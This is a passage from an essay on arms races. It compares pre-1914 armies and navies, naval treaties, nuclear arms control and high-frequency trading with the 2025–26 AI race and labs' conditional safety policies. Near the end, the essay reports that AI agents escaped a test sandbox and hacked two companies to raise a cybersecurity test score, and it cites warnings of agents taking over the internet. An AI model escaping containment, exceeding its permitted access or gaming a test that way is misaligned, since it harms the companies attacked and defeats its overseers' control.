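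Stevenson finds the same kind of window in 1870, when Prussia's generals preferred to fight before France could modernise its army. From these cases Stevenson concludes that a race is most dangerous when one side threatens to overtake the other. This danger does not make war inevitable. Even in the spring of 1914, German leaders were considering more railways, fortresses and conscripts as ways to keep their advantage without a war.

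### Whether armaments drove the crises

Some historians think this gives weapons too much importance. Stevenson concedes that the idea of action and reaction is only "a descriptive metaphor", because it cannot explain how a spiral starts. Maiolo (2021) describes scholars who see arms rivalries as symptoms of deeper political and economic disputes, and who worry that one side will arm too little to deter the other. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the powers before 1914 deliberately used build-ups to deter and intimidate one another. Russia did something similar in the autumn of 1912, when it kept 350,000 conscripts in uniform past their normal release.

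The 1930s are the best case for those who doubt that arms races cause wars. British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey had blamed the arms race for the First World War, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament a goal. But History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* observes that events then appeared to prove Grey wrong, because the democracies failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Herrmann's argument, because it concerns timing. According to a summary by the bookseller Powell's, Russia could not have fought a European war just after its defeat by Japan, and the land race that began in 1912 made the July crisis far more likely to lead to war than it would have been a decade earlier. Stevenson likewise calls the race necessary but not sufficient for the war. The evidence that it was necessary is fairly good, because German generals told their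 government in 1914 that the army was ready and that its position would get worse. But no document can show what would have happened without the race, and Bismarck's example suggests that a different chancellor might have ignored the same advice.

### The Washington system

After the war the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race, which none of them could easily afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap 66 ships, built or under construction, with a total of nearly 1.9 million tons. The treaty of February 1922 set these limits:

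| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers | Ratio for battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain (each) | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 3 |
| France, Italy (each) | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 1.67 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and the powers agreed to build almost none for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain partly because both promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. Without such bases, neither could easily send a fleet against Japan, and Japan's smaller fleet did not threaten their home waters, so none of the three had much to gain from a surprise attack.

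The Washington Naval Treaty created a regulated equilibrium, although it provided no inspectors. The powers had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how large it would be, and naval attachés could check much of this. Battleships took about three years to build, and only a few large yards could build them. If Japan had secretly started one extra ship of 35,000 tons and its rivals had noticed a year later, they could have finished a matching ship one year after Japan finished its own. During that year Japan would have had ten such ships instead of nine against America's fifteen, raising its ratio from 60 to 67 per cent. Cheating would have given Japan a small advantage for about a year and would probably have ended the treaty.

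Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty held each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, so navies began building them to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927 because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London treaty of 1930 limited the cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Some cruisers also weighed more than 10,000 tons, which was harder to detect than extra ships because an attaché could not see from the quay that a ship was a tenth too heavy.

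The system ended because Japan came to prefer an open race. Many of its naval officers had always held that Japan needed a fleet 70 per cent the size of America's, and they gained influence at home after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan secretly laid down the first of two battleships of about 64,000 tons, whose size American intelligence greatly underestimated.

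Leaving the treaty did not make Japan secure. In 1940 the United States authorised a fleet so large that Japan's ratio was bound to fall steeply within a few years. That prospect and the American oil embargo gave Japanese leaders a reason to fight early, much like Germany's in 1914. Carrier aircraft also gave them a means of striking first that had hardly existed in 1922, and in December 1941 these aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor. The conditions under which the treaty had kept the naval peace for 14 years had changed. The rivals no longer all preferred limits, and a surprise attack had become much more rewarding.

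### Nuclear weapons from Berlin to the first limits

The nuclear race began in earnest when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. For the next dozen years, neither side had a clear view of the other's forces. American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles. By then the United States had begun a large build-up of its own, partly because of this fear.

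The worst crises came in the same period. From 1958 to 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the new border there. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba that would have put much more of the United States within reach of Soviet weapons. An American spy plane photographed the sites before the missiles were ready, which gave President John F. Kennedy time to choose a naval blockade over an immediate attack. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

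The two governments then began to regulate the race piece by piece. During the crisis an urgent letter could take many hours to arrive, so in 1963 they set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. That year they also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, which remained legal because they could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell an underground test from an earthquake.

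The first limits on the weapons themselves came in 1972, ten years after Cuba. One agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only token defences against missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Satellites could count launchers, which, like battleships, were large and slow to build. But they could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreements did not limit that number. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, much as navies had turned to cruisers, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

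### Forces that can survive an attack

Submarines did more than the treaties to make it safe to wait. In a hypothetical attack, each side has 100 missiles, and one side aims a single warhead at each of the other's land-based missiles. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| Forces | Missiles the attacker has left | Missiles the defender has left |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, all on land | 0 | 20 |
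| Four warheads per missile, all on land | 75 | 20 |
| Four warheads per missile, half at sea | 87 | 60 |

Suppose two rivals each have 100 land-based missiles, and a strike that aims one warhead at each enemy missile destroys 80 percent of them. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire its whole arsenal, and the defender still has 20 missiles left. If each missile carries four, the attacker can do the same damage with 25 missiles and keep 75 in reserve, so multiple warheads make a first strike more tempting. If the defender moves half its missiles to submarines that the attacker cannot find, it has 60 left after the same kind of strike.

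A force that can survive an attack raises F, the loss a country suffers in a war when it strikes first. If being struck first would cause a loss of 100 and striking first would reduce that to 20, a country should strike whenever it thinks an attack is more than 20 per cent likely. If striking first reduces the loss only to 95, it should hold back unless it is more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. Each side also knows that the other has less reason to strike, which lowers p, its estimate of the chance of being attacked.

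The same reasoning explains why both sides agreed to stay almost undefended. A shield able to stop 20 missiles would be nearly useless against a full attack by 100. But if a first strike left the other side with only 20, the shield could stop them all, which would make striking first attractive. Limiting defences therefore protected both countries' ability to retaliate.

### How much was luck

The absence of nuclear war so far is limited evidence of safety, because it rules out only fairly high average risks. If the risk had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test, the chance of avoiding war throughout would have been about 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been about 21 per cent, and at 4 per cent about 4 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because people might not be here to study the record if there had been a nuclear war.

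On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would have been much larger and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A different officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

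Despite this objection, the design of the forces still matters, because a country whose submarines will survive can wait to see whether a warning is real. By the arithmetic above, leaders with vulnerable forces might launch on an alarm that they thought only 21 per cent likely to be true. But both countries also kept plans to launch on warning, because their silos and command centres remained vulnerable. Petrov's superiors might or might not have waited if they had received a confident warning. We cannot tell from the evidence how much of the credit belongs to submarines and how much to Petrov's judgment.

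### The end of the limits

Later treaties went further than those of 1972, but most of them have since ended. The United States left the 1972 ABM Treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last agreement on long-range weapons, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

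That month, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were holding no dialogue. President Vladimir Putin had said that Russia would observe the old limits for a year if the United States did the same.

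In July, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, claimed that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and refit some bombers for nuclear use (Mamrov, 2026, *Gatilov*, a report for Russian state media). He added that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. In September the Kremlin said arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

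On 19 November 2026 Putin, Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Its wording dates from the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). In 1985, however, the two sides were already negotiating about weapons.

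The nuclear balance is therefore no longer regulated, though it may still be stable. The submarines remain, and satellites still count launchers, but the rivals have lost the right to inspect each other's missiles and count the warheads inside. If a country has 400 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three, it can add 800 warheads without building another missile, and a rival without inspectors may take a long time to notice.

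A third large power also makes new limits harder to design. China refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, no set of numbers would satisfy both unless China had no warheads.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear race for guidance about AI and listed the usual objections to the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful as a source of concepts, a warning against policies that failed, and a way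 to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in it. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The Washington Treaty is a partial counter-example, since Japan accepted an inferior ratio for 14 years. But Japan received a promise about Pacific bases in return, and resentment of the ratio helped end the system.

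The arms limits that worked covered things that rivals could count and that took years to build. Several proposals for limiting AI therefore focus on advanced chips, as nuclear controls focus on uranium and plutonium. But rivals can learn little about what a model can do by counting the chips it runs on, much as they can learn little about warheads by counting the missiles that carry them. Companies can also copy a finished model far faster than a navy can build a ship.

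Nuclear deterrence is even harder to apply to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side could wait, absorb an attack and still retaliate. A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project must act before the project succeeds, possibly on doubtful intelligence. This pressure to act early makes the proposed arrangement more like Europe in 1914 than the standoff between nuclear-armed submarines.

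Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the late 1950s and early 1960s, which he compares to the present, and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. The Cuban missile crisis does show that a frightening confrontation can bring rivals to negotiate. But the first limits on missiles took another ten years, and they relied on satellites and on forces able to survive a first strike, which both sides had acquired in the meantime. A faster race might not allow that much time, and Ferguson's comparison covers only a crisis that ended without nuclear war.

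### The four cases side by side

| Race | Speed of response | What restrained it | What rivals could see | Reward for moving first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1898–1914 | A year or two to order, two or three to build | German finances | Ships, but not intentions | Small | Britain stayed ahead without an agreement |
| Armies, 1910–14 | Months to pass laws, years to take effect | Cost and unpopular conscription | Numbers and timetables | Large | Repeated crises, then war |
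| Navies, 1922–36 | About three years to build | Agreed limits and cost | Ships, but not their exact weight | Small until carriers improved | Stable until Japan left |
| Nuclear weapons since 1949 | Years to build, minutes to launch | Fear, then agreed limits | Little at first, then launchers | Large, then smaller | Severe crises until 1962, then limits that have lapsed |

The reward for moving first fits the results best. The two races with the worst crises were those where governments thought waiting might be disastrous, and the nuclear race became calmer as that fear declined. Being able to see a rival's arms helped where waiting was safe, as it was under the Washington Treaty, but before 1914 it meant Germany could tell when its own advantage would run out. In the laboratory experiment, students who bought rockets also struck more often when they could see a rival's weakness.

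The effect of treaties is harder to judge, because rivals sign them when they already want to stop. The naval powers that signed in 1922 were short of money, and by the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, both had built nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Some of the calm that followed these treaties would probably have come without them.

Four cases cannot prove much. If calm and crisis were equally likely and occurred by chance, any one feature would match the outcome in all four cases one time in sixteen, and at least one of four unrelated features would do so about 23 per cent of the time. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each race ended, which makes it easy to call the reward for moving first "large" where war followed. The cases are also not independent. The first two involved the same governments in the same years and ended in the same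 war, which also shaped the Washington Treaty. A better test would rate the reward for moving first from military plans alone, before looking at the outcome, and would include quiet races such as that of 1887–93, which few people remember because no war followed.

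## The race for speed in financial markets

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually for a tiny profit on each trade. They may race to trade the same stock more than 500 times in a day, which gives researchers many more races to compare than the handful of great-power arms races available to historians. Exchanges also time orders to the millionth of a second, so researchers can measure these races in unusual detail.

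### Why a small lead always pays

Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. A fund that holds the same companies' shares trades in and around New York, and the two prices normally move together. In both places, market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread. When the futures price jumps, the offers in New York are briefly out of date. Unless the market maker cancels in time, the trader whose order arrives first can buy at the old price and resell at the new one, which traders call latency arbitrage.

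An exchange's computer handles orders one at a time, so the first order to arrive gets the trade, however small its lead. Suppose ten equally fast firms see a price jump at the same moment, and one of them, the market maker, has an offer standing at the old price. The other nine try to take the offer while the market maker tries to cancel it, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten. A firm that becomes a microsecond (a millionth of a second) faster than the rest wins every time, whether the rest need a tenth of a second or a thousandth. When the others catch up, every firm has the same chance as before, but all of them have spent more. Market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses, so investors pay for the race when they trade.

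*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured gaps between Chicago and New York prices. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. But the median profit from trading on a gap hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on a futures contract.

Competition would have reduced the profit in most markets, but here it shortened the time available to take it, because the size of a price gap depends on how far the news moves the price before anyone can react. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. If being fast enough costs $5 million a year, fifteen firms can share that sum before another would lose money by joining. If the next generation of equipment costs $7.5 million, only ten firms can take part, but they still spend $75 million in total. Competition can therefore remove the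 firms' profits without ending the race. The race is an equilibrium because no firm gains by slowing down alone, and it can last as long as prices keep jumping and exchanges keep serving whoever arrives first.

### Counting the races

Ordinary market data omit failed orders, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone else competed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three researchers worked, obtained the messages using its legal powers. The table gives the paper's main results for the 100 largest companies.

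| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The races cost other traders about 0.005 per cent of the value of a trade, or 50p on £10,000. That hardly matters to a household, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This global figure is much less certain than the London ones because they extrapolated it from one exchange in one autumn.

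Few researchers can check whether the pattern has changed since then. *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, a 2026 study of data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), found orders clustered microseconds apart. Races between traders are the leading explanation, but the public data don't include the losing attempts.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, published joint findings about the collapse on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

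Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon sold again, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this "hot potato" trading probably made the program sell faster. If volume is 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 1,800. If traders double the volume by passing the same contracts among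 themselves, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

By 28 seconds past 2.45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The CME's computers then paused trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares, partly because traders who bought cheap futures sold shares at the same time. Many investors had also placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a share falls to a set price, and there were few buyers for these shares. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3.08, the futures had almost recovered. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according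 to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

### The dispute over the causes

In the official account, the large sale triggered the crash. Nanex, a market data company, objected that the seller had only placed offers and waited for buyers, but later research found that half of the seller's orders were to sell immediately at the market price. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but his main program had stopped about five minutes before the low, so it cannot explain the crash by itself.

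The role of the fast traders is also in dispute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. Together, these traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders held too little either to cause the crash or to prevent it, though they first slowed the fall and then made it worse. The official report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent evidence.

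CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence best. The same sale might have done little harm on a calmer day, or if the program had stopped when prices fell.

### What a halt can do

The CME designed its pause to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. If executing these orders would move the price of the E-mini by more than a set limit (6 index points at the time), the exchange stops all trades in it. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction sets the price at which trading restarts. The pause lasts five seconds, which is long enough for other programs to respond to an unusually low price.

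A trading halt is less effective if traders can go to another exchange. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, but shares trade on many. When the New York Stock Exchange paused trading in some shares that afternoon, sellers moved to other exchanges, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *a fat finger and unintended consequences*, a post on a bankers' forum. The SEC and the main exchanges then agreed on a common rule that would stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

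Later episodes exposed other limits of trading halts. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. The pauses made it harder to correct the funds' prices, because traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading. Halts can interrupt a mechanical chain of selling, but they cannot restore a price that has fallen for good reason. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the whole American market halted four times after falls of 7 per cent. On three of those days it closed even lower, down as much as 12 per cent.

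A trading halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. On 7 January, investors hurried to sell before the market closed, and the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

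*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 study that simulated markets with AI trading agents, tested a control that stops the agents after an unusual price move. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the control stopped them an average of 0.6 times per calm hour at a threshold of three standard deviations and 0.2 times at five. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also allows larger real falls to occur without triggering the control.

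### Slowing the race itself

Trading halts don't reduce the reward for speed. A speed bump, which is a short deliberate delay, is meant to reduce it. If the bump delays every order equally, the fastest trader is still first. An asymmetric bump delays only orders that accept an existing offer, which gives the market maker who posted the offer time to cancel it. With a one-millisecond bump, a rival must be more than a millisecond faster than the market maker to trade before the offer is cancelled.

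*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested symmetric and asymmetric speed bumps in a laboratory market. Without a bump, players spent 75 per cent of their money on speed. Asymmetric bumps cut that spending by 20 per cent, while symmetric ones had little effect.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay orders that took offers by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers there earned more, at the expense of other market makers and of the market as a whole. The fast market makers could watch trades on other exchanges and cancel their offers before the delayed orders arrived. Another study found no direct effect on spreads.

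Budish and colleagues proposed a larger change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, all the firms would make the same auction and have to compete on price.

Taiwan offers the closest real test, though in reverse, because its stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had been the only major market to use such auctions all day, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that market makers then lost substantially more to faster or better-informed traders, though a fall in other trading costs partly offset this. Volume also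 rose, probably because of latency arbitrage. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm with a stake in the answer, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and judged the change a success, with more trading, narrower spreads and steadier prices.

The finding about market makers' losses supports the theory behind batch auctions, but it does not show whether they are better overall, because the switch came during the pandemic's market turmoil and Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart rather than a tenth of a second.

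*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that no major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions. One reason is that exchanges earn money by selling speed, such as faster data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. American rules have also hindered asymmetric speed bumps. The SEC did not approve one that the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed. The consultancy Greenwich attributes this largely to a rule that protects the best displayed price, because other exchanges would have had to respect offers that their customers could reach only after a delay. According to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*, the SEC proposed to rescind that rule in 2026. Rescinding it could weaken the objection.

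### Stable strategies, sudden breakdowns

The flash crash did not require any of the fast traders to change strategy. Each firm's strategy could have been its best response to the others' both before and during the crash. In a model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues describe, crashes occur in equilibrium, even without bad news about the companies. Being present all the time is costly for market makers in the model, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden large sale.

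Stop-loss orders can have the same effect. Suppose investors' orders trigger at falls spread evenly between 3 and 8 per cent, and executing all of them would push the price down by another 10 percentage points. A sudden fall of 2.9 per cent triggers no orders, but a fall of 3.1 per cent triggers 2 per cent of them. That takes the total fall to 3.3 per cent, which triggers more orders, and the process continues until all of them have been executed and the price is down 13.1 per cent. This can happen even though each investor's order may be a sensible precaution and the market is stable against small disturbances.

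*Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) compares such a market to a neuron, which does not respond to a weak signal but fires fully after a slightly stronger one. In its model, investors measure losses from a moving average of past prices, so the speed of a fall matters as well as its size. If the average has a memory of one hour, a price that falls steadily by 1 per cent an hour never drops more than about 1 per cent below it. A fall of 10 per cent spread evenly over ten hours would therefore trigger none of the orders in the example, but an immediate fall of 10 per cent would trigger all of them.

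We therefore need to ask separately whether the racers' strategies have settled and whether the system they form can absorb a shock. Estimates of how much trading is a reaction to earlier trading may help answer the second question.

### What other races lack

The flash crash did little lasting damage, partly because the CME could halt all E-mini trading at once, so no trader fell behind the others by pausing. In July 1914, no one had authority over all the European governments, and an army that stopped mobilising while the others continued would have fallen behind.

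Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards. A government cannot reverse a missile strike, and a developer cannot recall every copy of an AI model it has published. The five-second pause worked only because the companies were still worth about as much as they had been that morning, so buyers had a reason to return. After a confrontation between states, there may be no earlier position that both sides would still accept.

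## The AI race as observed in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can halt all AI developers at once, the way the Chicago exchange halted trading in its futures, so each developer has to judge how cautious it can be while still competing. Since 2025, two of the leading companies have published safety policies that make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

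OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. In the April 2025 version, the company reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

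Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. A note in the October 2024 version already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge, according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to TIME, the policy promises a delay only if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

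Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as later saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a claim that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Unlike the careful firm in the first section's example, Anthropic might well survive a pause and still think it pointless.

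The argument is sound for a company level with its rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such a firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone, whereas a leader can, and Anthropic's new condition follows the same logic. But Anthropic's own executives decide whether it is ahead, and in a close race they can easily conclude that it is not. OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see, but one careless release is enough to trigger it. If every developer had the same clause, one such release could free all the others from their full requirements, much as one rioter could set off Granovetter's crowd.

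Critics think the February decision showed that Anthropic had put the race first. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

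Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company by describing a "race to the top", in which a successful company that behaves responsibly pushes others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals both to compete on safety and to develop AI faster, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

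### What one refusal cost

In the same month that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI had the same red lines, and 70 of its employees signed an open letter of solidarity. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that week, on terms that Frontier Voices says the department had refused to offer Anthropic.

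The customer that Anthropic lost went straight to a rival, as the theory of selection predicts. But the refusal did not drive Anthropic out of the race. By September it had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, and Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning. Anthropic could refuse one large customer because it had many others. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same decision.

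### Calls to slow down together

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

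A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,095 signers among about 26,000 employees at the companies he checked, or 4 per cent, with a higher share among the best-known names. The statement is good evidence that influential insiders wanted the option of slowing down. It is weak evidence about the other 96 per cent, many of whom may never have been asked.

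In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do far more damage, perhaps taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

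He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

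Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. That step is useful because it shortens the detection lag, which would make a later agreement easier to check.

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. Martin says the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. A company in that position risks little by agreeing in public, whatever it intends to do. On 29 September, OpenAI joined a White House accord on safety and also launched a range of products intended to make AI more capable and independent.

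### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

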